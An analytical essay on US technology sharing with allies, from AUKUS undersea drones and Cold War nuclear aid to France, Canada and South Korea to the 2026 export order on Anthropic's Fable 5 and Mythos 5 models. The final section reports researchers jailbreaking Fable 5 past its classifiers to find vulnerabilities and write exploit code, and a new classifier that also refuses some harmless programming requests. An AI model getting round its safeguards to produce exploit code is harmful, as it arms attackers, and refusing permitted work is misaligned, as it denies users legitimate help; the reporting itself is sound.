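On 30 May 2026 the defence ministers announced the first "signature project" of Pillar II, which will develop sensors, weapons and other payloads for undersea drones. They promised the first deliveries in 2027. The ministers want the drones to protect seabed cables, hunt submarines, clear mines and carry out strikes, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026).

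Each country will keep its own drones. ExecutiveGov (2026), citing the official fact sheet, reports that the partners will start with national payloads that fit their own vehicles and later develop and produce other payloads together. They also plan common standards and shared control systems. A sensor developed in Australia could then fit a British drone.

John Healey, the British defence secretary, admitted at the launch that "for too long on AUKUS we have talked too much and delivered too little", quoted in Baird Maritime's *AUKUS pillar two lunges for an operational capability*. The project has since produced some visible results, including a test on 13 September in which the British experimental drone Excalibur launched an unarmed Mk 48 torpedo at a range in Scotland. Rafidiarimanda (2026) notes in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* that the torpedo was an American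 and Australian design and that the test was meant to prove the connection between weapon and drone. The torpedo was not new, but the test was useful evidence that the partners could combine their equipment.

In October Australia revealed payloads for three of its uncrewed vessels and took some of them to a joint exercise off California, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). The exercise involved more than 40 crewed and uncrewed technologies, UA.News reports.

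The project also needs technology on the excluded list. Undersea drones need sonar, and some of their payloads will be classified, but the list covers the main sonar systems and the know-how to design classified payloads. The partners can still share these under individual licenses or government agreements, but doing so causes the kind of delay the exemption was supposed to avoid. At the May meeting the ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list. In September the State Department issued a rule that eased ITAR controls on certain undersea drones from 19 October, according to CM Trade Law (2026). This helps, but the more valuable secrets are often in the equipment the drones carry.

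### Computing and laboratories

Better export rules do not give allies access to American computers, and Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that this lack of access is now Pillar II's main weakness. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers for AI research. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, all of them American. Under the order, officials need only explore collaboration with international partners "to the extent appropriate".

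Sofi points out that Pillar II is a defense partnership and has no authority over Department of Energy laboratories. Australia and Britain could build their own supercomputers, but that is slow and expensive. They could also rent commercial computing or ask for access to American facilities one project at a time, but both require new security arrangements for each program. He proposes giving allied governments the same kind of research agreement that American companies receive, with agreed defense subjects approved in advance. Australia would keep control of any model trained on its submarine recordings.

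His proposal is practical, and the hypersonic arrangement shows that the three governments can agree to share expensive facilities. But he probably exaggerates how much the existing projects need a supercomputer. The teams at Upavon retrained their models during a flight, and software that sorts sonar signals can be far smaller than a general-purpose AI model. For such work, good recordings and time on a test range may be scarcer than computing power. The computing shortage would matter more if the partners tried to build one large model for all their forces.

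The official language gives the allies little assurance. The Genesis order permits cooperation but does not guarantee it, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 refers to using allies' "capabilities and insights" for collective defense. An Australian research team could not plan around either statement, because neither specifies how much computing time the team would get or who would own the resulting model.

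## Why some allies were helped and others refused

Most of the allies described so far got at least part of what they wanted, so they are poor evidence of why the United States agreed. An ally it refused may have had the same qualifications. France, Canada and South Korea each wanted nuclear technology that Washington could supply or block, and each had more difficulty than Britain in 1958 or Australia in 2024.

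### Fuel for France, but no reactor

France could not join the exchange of weapon designs in 1958 because it had not yet tested a bomb. The French asked why Congress could not change the law, according to Time's *NATO Difficult Partner*. Charles de Gaulle, who had returned to power that June, also wanted France to join the United States and Britain in directing Western strategy, but was still waiting for a satisfactory answer.

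A submarine reactor should have been easier to obtain, since the 1958 amendment set no progress test for military reactors. France had been interested in one since December 1957. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959), American officials were working on two offers by March 1959, one of nuclear material without any classified information and the other of a complete reactor. Doubts about French security had delayed the reactor, but France had agreed to run the project through its military establishment, which the Americans had cleared, instead of its atomic energy commission. The paper suggested that the reactor could go forward within two weeks.

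The United States never sold France a submarine reactor. Senator Clinton Anderson of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opposed the transfer, and Admiral Rickover encouraged him by arguing that the submarine was America's "last major secret". De Gaulle was also withdrawing the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO, which did not legally prevent a sale but gave Anderson another argument. In April John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the Secretary of State that most of the commissioners opposed a classified reactor agreement, even though security in the French defence ministry seemed adequate.

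The State Department memorandum of that conversation also shows that Livingston Merchant, a department official, had been careful to blame the delay on bureaucratic, legal and security problems rather than the fleet when explaining it to the French, though he was confident they "got the point". Security had become partly a polite excuse, so the official reasons for a refusal are not always the real ones.

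On 7 May 1959 the two governments signed the smaller deal. The United States would sell France a fixed quantity of enriched uranium over ten years for a land-based prototype submarine reactor, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. France had to design the reactor itself. France's first nuclear-powered submarine, *Le Redoutable*, entered service in 1971, eight years after HMS *Dreadnought*.

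France was also a difficult partner in NATO's nuclear sharing. West Germany had signed its own agreement two days before the French fuel deal (United Nations, *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy*, 1960), but France refused to allow American nuclear weapons on its territory for any forces unless it had primary control over them. A later State Department *Editorial Note* calls this the most immediate and acute problem Eisenhower faced over nuclear sharing in 1960.

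Yet in April 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission allowed talks on giving French forces in NATO the restricted data and classified equipment they needed to train with American weapons. The Joint Committee heard the case for the resulting agreement in September 1961. The U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961) includes a State Department letter asking for action before Congress adjourned, and Congress acted within weeks. The legislators who had resisted sharing a reactor were much less worried about training French crews to use weapons that stayed in American custody.

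### An offer of Polaris

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. That August it offered full cooperation in NATO in exchange for Polaris missiles without warheads, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960). American officials could not agree on changing the law to help France, and no deal followed.

Two years later the United States came close to proposing the same bargain itself. In autumn 1962 the Kennedy administration announced the sale to France of a nuclear-powered submarine like USS Nautilus. Time's *World Sighted Sub* described the announcement as a sign that Washington was beginning to accept de Gaulle's view of France as a nuclear power, but warned that Congress might block the sale. France never received the submarine.

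After agreeing at Nassau in December 1962 to sell Polaris to Britain, Kennedy offered it to France too. Time's *France the Cautious Amorist* reports that American officials called the terms "similar" to Britain's but said they could not be "identical". When a reporter reminded de Gaulle that Kennedy was offering him the missiles, he replied, "Are you really sure?" Kennedy explained his thinking to the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, over lunch on a yacht in Florida. *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962), the ambassador's account, says that one aim was to help both Britain and France acquire an effective nuclear capability.

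De Gaulle rejected the offer in January 1963. France had neither submarines to carry the missiles nor warheads to fit them, so the offer would have been of little use for years. He also objected to assigning French nuclear forces to NATO, as Britain had agreed to do.

By then, France's own progress was no longer the main obstacle. At a press conference that August, reported in NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France*, Kennedy said categorically that he recognised France as a nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Act. He said the problem was also how to organise the defence of the West, not just how to interpret the Act. The Joint Committee might have disagreed with him about the Act, since it expected an ally to have done much more than hold a few tests.

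American officials also worried about how other countries would react. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Under Secretary of State Ball argued against helping France while the United States was completing a treaty with the Soviet Union to ban most nuclear tests. He expected Moscow to accuse Washington of bad faith if it gave France the knowledge that testing would otherwise provide. China would then press the Soviet Union for similar help. He thought the greatest danger lay in relations with West Germany. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) notes that Kennedy had made the same point to Macmillan, telling him that helping France would make the Germans significantly more likely to want nuclear weapons.

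President Johnson turned American opposition to nuclear aid for France into formal policy in April 1964. Two years later de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military structure, and the Americans lost their easiest way to influence how France used anything they gave it.

### Secret advice in the 1970s

In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly helped the French nuclear force since the early 1970s. He had interviewed more than 100 former officials. Declassified documents later confirmed much of his account but showed that the help began in 1970 rather than 1973. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes more than fifty of these documents.

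France made the first approach in December 1969, asking the Pentagon for help with missile reliability, re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads on their way down) and navigation by the stars. Richard Nixon met Georges Pompidou, de Gaulle's successor, the following February and decided "to be forthcoming". His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, opposed sharing star navigation because it could make French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet forces, and the United States withheld it.

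In March 1971 Nixon approved what his staff called minimal aid to France. The United States would help France make its existing missiles more reliable but would not help it develop new ones. That June the two countries agreed that France would send written summaries of its technical problems, American experts would reply with advice, and the two sides would then meet. The French said this help saved them time and money.

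Separate talks on weapon safety began in 1972, after officials had won over the chairman of the Joint Committee. The Americans could explain the principles of the coded locks on their weapons but not the details.

France soon asked for more help. In 1973 its defence minister, Robert Galley, wanted advice on the fission trigger that sets off a thermonuclear warhead. The law barred the United States from giving him the design, so he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for what officials called "negative guidance". French scientists would describe what they were doing, and the Americans would tell them when they were going wrong. Both men thought this did not need the consent of Congress.

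Their legal argument looks weak. American law defines Restricted Data by its subject, and a well-informed "no" about a trigger design conveys data about that subject. Telling a laboratory which of two methods is wrong teaches it almost as much as naming the right one. Ullman concluded that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The White House confirmed that it had shared some weapons information since 1972 but denied breaking the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. France also confirmed the help but insisted that its forces did not depend on foreign technology (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989)).

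It is not clear when the Americans gave negative guidance, or how much. In 1975 a White House official told the French that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. Tertrais notes in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president from 1974 to 1981, mentioned the technique in his memoirs. Ullman thought cooperation was probably most intense under Giscard and Jimmy Carter, but his sources admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch once they were allowed to talk.

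Kissinger said he wanted to make Galley "drool" and then give him little for a while. He hoped that rivalry between France and Britain would keep Western Europe from uniting against American policy, and he said the real return for American help would be the "basic orientation of French policy". When Washington and Paris quarrelled over the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, work on the latest French requests stopped, though earlier missile assistance continued. In June 1975 President Ford authorised help with protecting French missiles and information on multiple re-entry vehicles.

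### Canada's plan for a nuclear navy

Canada worked on the wartime atomic project but chose not to build its own bomb. It still signed a military agreement with the United States, the Government of Canada's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1959), which credits both countries with "substantial and material contributions" to their mutual defense. Canada made its most serious request for sensitive nuclear technology much later.

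In June 1987 the Canadian government announced that it would buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines. They would patrol the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Arctic, where diesel-electric submarines cannot stay under the ice for long. The government estimated the cost at about C$8 billion, which critics considered much too low. The candidates were Britain's Trafalgar class and France's smaller Rubis class.

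Britain needed American consent to sell Canada its submarine because the reactor descended from one that Westinghouse had sold Britain in 1958. The US Navy disliked the plan. Its officers worried about protecting their reactor secrets and about accidents that could turn the public against nuclear-powered ships. They also operated submarines in the Arctic and did not want to tell another navy where they were. Canada regarded the Northwest Passage as internal waters, while the United States considered it an international strait. With submarines under the ice, Canada would be better able to enforce its claim.

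President Reagan nevertheless told Prime Minister Brian Mulroney in 1988 that he would support the transfer. The French alternative may have helped Canada. The United States had much less control over a French reactor, so if it had blocked the British sale, Canada could still have bought nuclear-powered submarines from France, and Britain would have lost the contract. Canada cancelled the program in its April 1989 budget, mainly because of the cost, before choosing a design, so Congress never had to decide.

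The Canadian case therefore suggests that American opposition can delay a transfer and make it more expensive, but it was not a clear refusal. It also shows that the conditions of a sale can last for decades, since those attached to the reactor the United States sold Britain in 1958 still gave it a say in a British sale to Canada thirty years later.

### Approval without fuel for South Korea

In autumn 2025 President Trump approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and said on social media that the South Koreans would build them in Philadelphia. According to Vanguard's *South Korea says to 'move forward' on nuclear subs with US* (2025), South Korea's national security adviser answered that the leaders had always discussed building them in South Korea, and the adviser considered the question settled.

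The approval was part of a larger bargain, which the two governments set out in a joint fact sheet in November. South Korea promised $200 billion in cash investment and $150 billion in shipbuilding cooperation. It also agreed to buy $25 billion of American military equipment and said it would provide $33 billion in support for American forces in the country. President Lee Jae Myung said he had also won support for more authority to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. China's ambassador objected that submarine cooperation went beyond commerce and affected the global non-proliferation system.

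South Korea wants to build the submarine itself and needs the United States mainly for fuel. The fact sheet promised cooperation on finding fuel, but The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), an opinion article by a retired navy captain, points out that this promise did not guarantee American supplies or a delivery date. South Korea proposes low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb and so would carry less risk than the weapons-grade fuel in Australia's submarines. The form of the fuel and what happens to it after use would still have to be agreed.

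Progress in 2026 was slow:

- Formal talks on carrying out the deal began in Seoul in early June, as Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reported. A South Korean official said afterwards that both governments saw the submarines as an important alliance capability (The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability* (2026)).
- Later that month Eliot Kang, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, expected a long road ahead and warned that talk in South Korea of acquiring nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations. Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, reported his remarks.
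- In September South Korea formally told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it wanted to begin consultations under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, the provision Australia is using.
- At the end of October a senior presidential official said that the security talks were on hold and the second round had no date.
- On 6 November South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a basic strategy for acquiring the first submarine. The project would start in 2027, with a launch in the mid-2030s and deployment later that decade.

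South Korea still had no agreement on fuel. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the country was seeking a military arrangement under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act to avoid revising its civil nuclear agreement. A procurement official cited AUKUS as a precedent. The Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, had not taken a position against the submarines, but a former South Korean vice defence minister expected the party's non-proliferation advocates to seek additional constraints.

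The case is unfinished, so it is not yet a success or a refusal, but it shows that a president's approval settles little by itself.

### What two general theories predict

Political scientists have looked for patterns across many countries. Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University studied what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: a state's transfer of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or facilities for producing such material. He identifies three conditions that affect whether a supplier will help:

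- The more powerful the supplier is compared with the recipient, the less likely it is to help.
- A supplier is more likely to help a state with which it shares an enemy.
- A supplier that depends less on a superpower, and so is less vulnerable to its pressure, is more likely to help.

The first condition matters because a strong state can threaten a weak one with its conventional forces, but loses much of this freedom once the weak state has nuclear weapons. A supplier that could never send its army into the recipient's territory loses little by helping it. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that these strategic circumstances matter most and that economic motives do not explain the transfers.

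Kroenig's clearest example is France's help to Israel, which began in the late 1950s. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona and supplied a weapon design. A review of Kroenig's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly explains that the two countries shared an enemy in Nasser's Egypt, which was supporting the rebels fighting France in Algeria. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but France was independent enough to ignore American opposition.

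A companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), examines the effects of this help. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and Kroenig counts three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, as recipients of sensitive assistance. In his statistical analysis, countries that received help were more likely to acquire the bomb, as were more industrialised countries. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help, did not get it, and never built a weapon. The pattern is plausible, but a country that works hard enough to find a supplier may also be unusually determined to build a bomb.

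Britain is not among his three recipients. His study of suppliers also concerns help to states without nuclear weapons, and Britain had tested its first bomb nearly six years before the Mutual Defense Agreement. The most extensive nuclear exchange between two allies therefore appears to fall outside his data, as does American help to France in the 1970s. NATO sharing does not fit either, because the bombs stay in American custody. Australia's fuel might fit the wording of his definition because it will be weapons-grade, but the suppliers will seal it inside a reactor, and his data end before the case began.

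His reasoning can still be extended to Britain. Once Britain had the bomb, the United States had already lost whatever freedom a British arsenal would take away, and better British warheads would take away little more. That would explain why Congress made an ally's progress the test for sharing weapon designs. The explanation does not fit France as well. France had the bomb from 1960 and faced the same Soviet enemy, but the United States waited ten years before helping it and then helped in secret.

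In *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller (2019) emphasise competition between the superpowers. They treat the United States and the Soviet Union as the heads of rival groups of states and ask why both abandoned secrecy in the 1950s. They identify three ways in which such groups influence one another. A rival can embarrass a leading state for keeping technology from its followers (competitive shaming) or offer those followers more (outbidding). The two leading states can also work together to limit what either group receives (inter-hierarchy cooperation).

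This theory explains when the United States helped its allies better than it explains which ones it helped. The Soviet Union helped China build plants to make bomb material from 1958 to 1960, just as the United States was reopening cooperation with Britain. Ball's memorandum fits the idea of cooperation between rivals, because he opposed helping France partly to protect an agreement with Moscow and keep the Soviet Union from helping China. But competition with the Soviet Union affected Britain and France alike, so it cannot explain why the United States treated them so differently.

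### Six conditions in nine cases

Judging from this history, six conditions might lead a state to share a technology: an adversary already has it or is close to it, the ally has made progress on its own, the supplier trusts the ally's security, the supplier keeps a hold on the technology, the ally offers something valuable in return, and the legislature is willing to permit the transfer. A hold is anything that lets the supplier limit later use, such as custody, a consent rule or control over the next delivery. Each score below refers to the time of the American decision and to the technology the ally wanted, and several are debatable.

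| Ally and date | Adversary has or nears it | Ally's progress | Trust in security | Supplier's hold | Value in return | Willing legislature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Refusal |
| Britain, 1958 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weapon designs and a reactor |
| NATO hosts, from 1957 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, with custody | Use under American custody |
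| France, 1959 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Uranium fuel only |
| France, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Doubtful | Offer of missiles, which France rejected |
| France, 1970s | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Bypassed on weapon design | Missile help and some indirect weapon advice |
| Canada, 1987–89 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Never tested | American support, then Canadian cancellation |
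| Australia, 2021–24 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement to supply sealed reactors |
| South Korea, 2025–26 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Undecided | Yes | Never tested | Political approval without fuel |

A shared adversary was present in every case in which the United States provided or approved help, so it may be necessary. It is not sufficient, because it was also present when the United States refused France. The condition is easy to meet, since opposition to the same adversary is usually what makes two countries allies. A case in which the United States shared sensitive technology with an ally that had a different enemy would be more informative, but the nine cases include none.

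Every transfer the United States made openly required a willing Congress. The Nixon administration avoided Congress when it helped France in the 1970s, but only by limiting itself to secret advice that it could later deny was a transfer. Congress's view usually depended partly on the other conditions, though. Anderson cited both Rickover's wish for secrecy and the French fleet in arguing against the reactor, and legislators accepted NATO sharing because the bombs stayed in American custody.

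The United States had to trust an ally both to keep secrets and to use the technology responsibly. The British spy cases raised the fear of leaks. With South Korea, the concern is that a government could protect every document and still later decide to build a bomb. Every arrangement required some trust, but the amount depended on how much was shared. A NATO pilot learned little about how to make a weapon, so the host country did not have to meet the standard that Britain met in 1958.

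Every ally that received help offered something the Americans wanted, whether plutonium, air bases or a friendlier foreign policy. But offering more did not reliably produce a better result. France offered full cooperation in NATO in 1960 and got no missiles. South Korea promised hundreds of billions of dollars and still had no fuel agreement a year later. Kroenig's finding about economic motives also suggests that payment can make a transfer more attractive without removing a supplier's reasons for refusing.

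An ally's technical progress and the supplier's control over what it shared varied most with the level of sharing. US law allowed only allies with successful weapons programs to receive the knowledge to make a bomb. NATO countries that hosted American weapons needed no such program, and the United States kept control of the weapons through custody and coded locks. Britain had made more progress by 1958 and accepted looser control, since the United States could not take back a design that British scientists had learned. France had made progress by 1963 but would not accept American control. This suggests that progress and control can partly replace each other, because the supplier has less to protect when an ally already has the technology, and an ally that lacks it has to accept tighter limits.

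The list leaves out at least one important consideration, the effect on other countries. American officials refused France partly because they feared that West Germany would want the same treatment. South Korea's use of AUKUS as a precedent shows that they had reason to worry. Britain was a safer exception in 1958 because the progress test excluded every other ally. An exception for a country without nuclear weapons is much harder to limit to that country.

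Nine cases are too few to prove which of these conditions the United States required. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and three of the nine cases concern the same country. So much changed for Britain between 1946 and 1958 that comparing those years cannot isolate a single cause. The scores also depend on hindsight, and an ally can seem more trustworthy once the United States has agreed to help it. Some allies may also never have asked because they expected a refusal.

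Comparing France in 1963 and 1970 is more useful. France was a nuclear power in both years, and its departure from NATO's military structure in between had weakened American influence over it. The main change was political. De Gaulle resigned in 1969, and Nixon was less worried than his predecessors about the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted better relations with Paris. This change and the freeze on new French requests after October 1973 suggest that political leaders had a good deal of freedom even when the six conditions stayed much the same.

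### Why Australia qualified

Australia is the hardest case to explain if an ally must have made progress of its own to receive help. It had no naval reactor program and only a small research reactor. France was further along in 1959 but received only fuel, and Canada had built its own power reactors long before it faced opposition from the US Navy.

Australia's willingness to accept American control explains much of why it was helped when other allies were refused. It agreed to sealed reactors and gave up enrichment and reprocessing for its submarine fuel, whereas de Gaulle withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command. Australia's lack of a nuclear industry may also have helped, because the country would need years to build the plants and train the specialists to make bombs from submarine fuel. South Korea has a large reactor industry and wants to design its own submarine. This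 makes it a more capable partner but leaves the United States with less control, especially if South Korea also gains the right to enrich uranium.

The age of the technology matters too. When Rickover called the nuclear submarine the last major secret, the US Navy had operated one for only four years and the Soviet Union had just put its first to sea. By 2021 Russia, China, France and India all had nuclear-powered submarines. The United States still had valuable secrets to protect, particularly about long-lasting fuel and quiet operation, but it and Britain were no longer the only countries that had mastered the technology.

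China's naval growth made Australian bases more valuable, so Australia could offer more than money. It is difficult to tell whether the bases mattered more than the sealed reactors, because the partners adopted both parts of the bargain together and no similar ally asked for a submarine while offering only one.

The decision to help Australia is also provisional. By late 2026 Australia had received information, training and a legal agreement, but no reactor. The lack of earlier progress could still cause trouble when a future US president has to certify that the country is ready for the submarines. Canada also had a US president's support in 1988, but it never ordered a nuclear-powered submarine.

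## Allied access to American frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026 the United States also had to decide how much access its allies should have to frontier AI. The question became urgent that spring, when Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model can help attackers exploit flaws as well as help defenders fix them, so Anthropic offered it only to selected users. The American and British governments got access first. Organizations in about 15 more countries later got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos models in cyber defense.

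The foreign partners had only hosted access. A bank in an allied country, for example, could submit its code and get back a list of weaknesses. The disputes of the following months were about this kind of access and about testing models before release, neither of which gives an ally the model weights.

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The institute, which the British government created in 2023, tests advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers.

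### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. It made no exception for allies. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

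Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. An unnamed official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

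Officials had few ways other than export law to compel AI developers to cooperate. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that let the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary.

The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models the company tested could also write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If that is right, the order denied Britain and Japan a capability that China already had.

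Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only the reported technique. Officials could reasonably worry that somebody would soon find a better technique and gain access to Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic had said that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It tried to keep successful attacks narrow or make them expensive, and it monitored users to stop attacks quickly.

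Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes the disagreement as one between two theories of control. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if the model adds materially to what adversaries can already do, which spares companies and allies from controls that achieve little. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability. This is easier to administer, and its supporters can argue that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread. Anthropic's defense depended on the first theory, so it could not satisfy an official who held the second.

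Some of the government's reasons remain uncertain. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared the group would copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had taken his concerns to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm that when questioned in Congress. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

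### Can using a model be an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many civilian goods and technologies with military uses. They are separate from ITAR, so the AUKUS exemption from arms licensing did not help Britain or Australia. The department used two legal tools:

- With an "is-informed" letter, the export control bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish a general rule first.
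- Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a British colleague has therefore exported it to Britain.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two sources of authority. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear. But the firm knew of no precedent for using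 these grounds to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful that a customer who uses a hosted model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, source code or design. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department did not yet have it.

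The department's best answer is that a user could acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In distillation, somebody puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the replies. The Harvard essay compares the model's replies to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not turn an answer from Fable into an export.

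The critics seem to have the better legal argument about customers. The order was easier to defend as applied to any foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so customers regained access to Fable, but the extent of the department's powers remained unsettled.

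### The British request and the G7

By the following Tuesday, unnamed sources had told the New York Post that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had requested a "carve-out" for British citizens and companies. The story, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), quotes an administration official who said that exempting even an ally in the G7, a group of seven large democracies, would be "completely illogical".

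Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, relays a similar Telegraph report, in which one source saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain and officials thought any easing would more likely apply to the whole world than to selected allies. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, writes that Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House. But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had not asked for an exemption, according to the Russian technology site vc.ru.

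Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since British officials may have pressed for the return of the models without formally asking for a British exemption. Downing Street had reason to deny making a request that had failed, and American officials may have wanted to look firm. Reports in two newspapers are fairly good evidence that some lobbying took place, although their reporters may have spoken to the same people. It is clearer that Britain received no exemption.

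The official's use of "illogical" is understandable if the government wanted to keep the models from as many people as possible while it secured its own systems. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A criminal in Ohio could try Amazon's technique as easily as one in Leeds. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, an order limited to foreigners would have left the criminal in Ohio free to try it.

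The allies objected mainly to being treated like adversaries. The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Brookings, a Washington research institute, compared the damage to that caused by Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance, and warned that allies would treat the United States as an adversary in return. The shutdown also gave European politicians who wanted less dependence on American technology an example to cite.

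The G7 held its summit in the same week, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attended a lunch there for company leaders on 17 June. The governments discussed access for "trusted partners". The Commerce Department used the phrase nine days later to mean particular organizations, although an ally would naturally take it to mean friendly countries.

### Restored to Americans first

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption therefore covered a British engineer working for one of these organizations but not a British power company. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the original order.

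| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organizations |
| 1 July | The general public worldwide | Approved American organizations |

The worldwide easing that officials had predicted applied to Fable 5 but not to Mythos 5. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5, the stronger model, was returning only to US-based organizations with federal approval. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described the administration as still blocking allies from the most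 powerful models while criticizing Europe for not having a stronger AI industry.

Anthropic had made concessions during the talks. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

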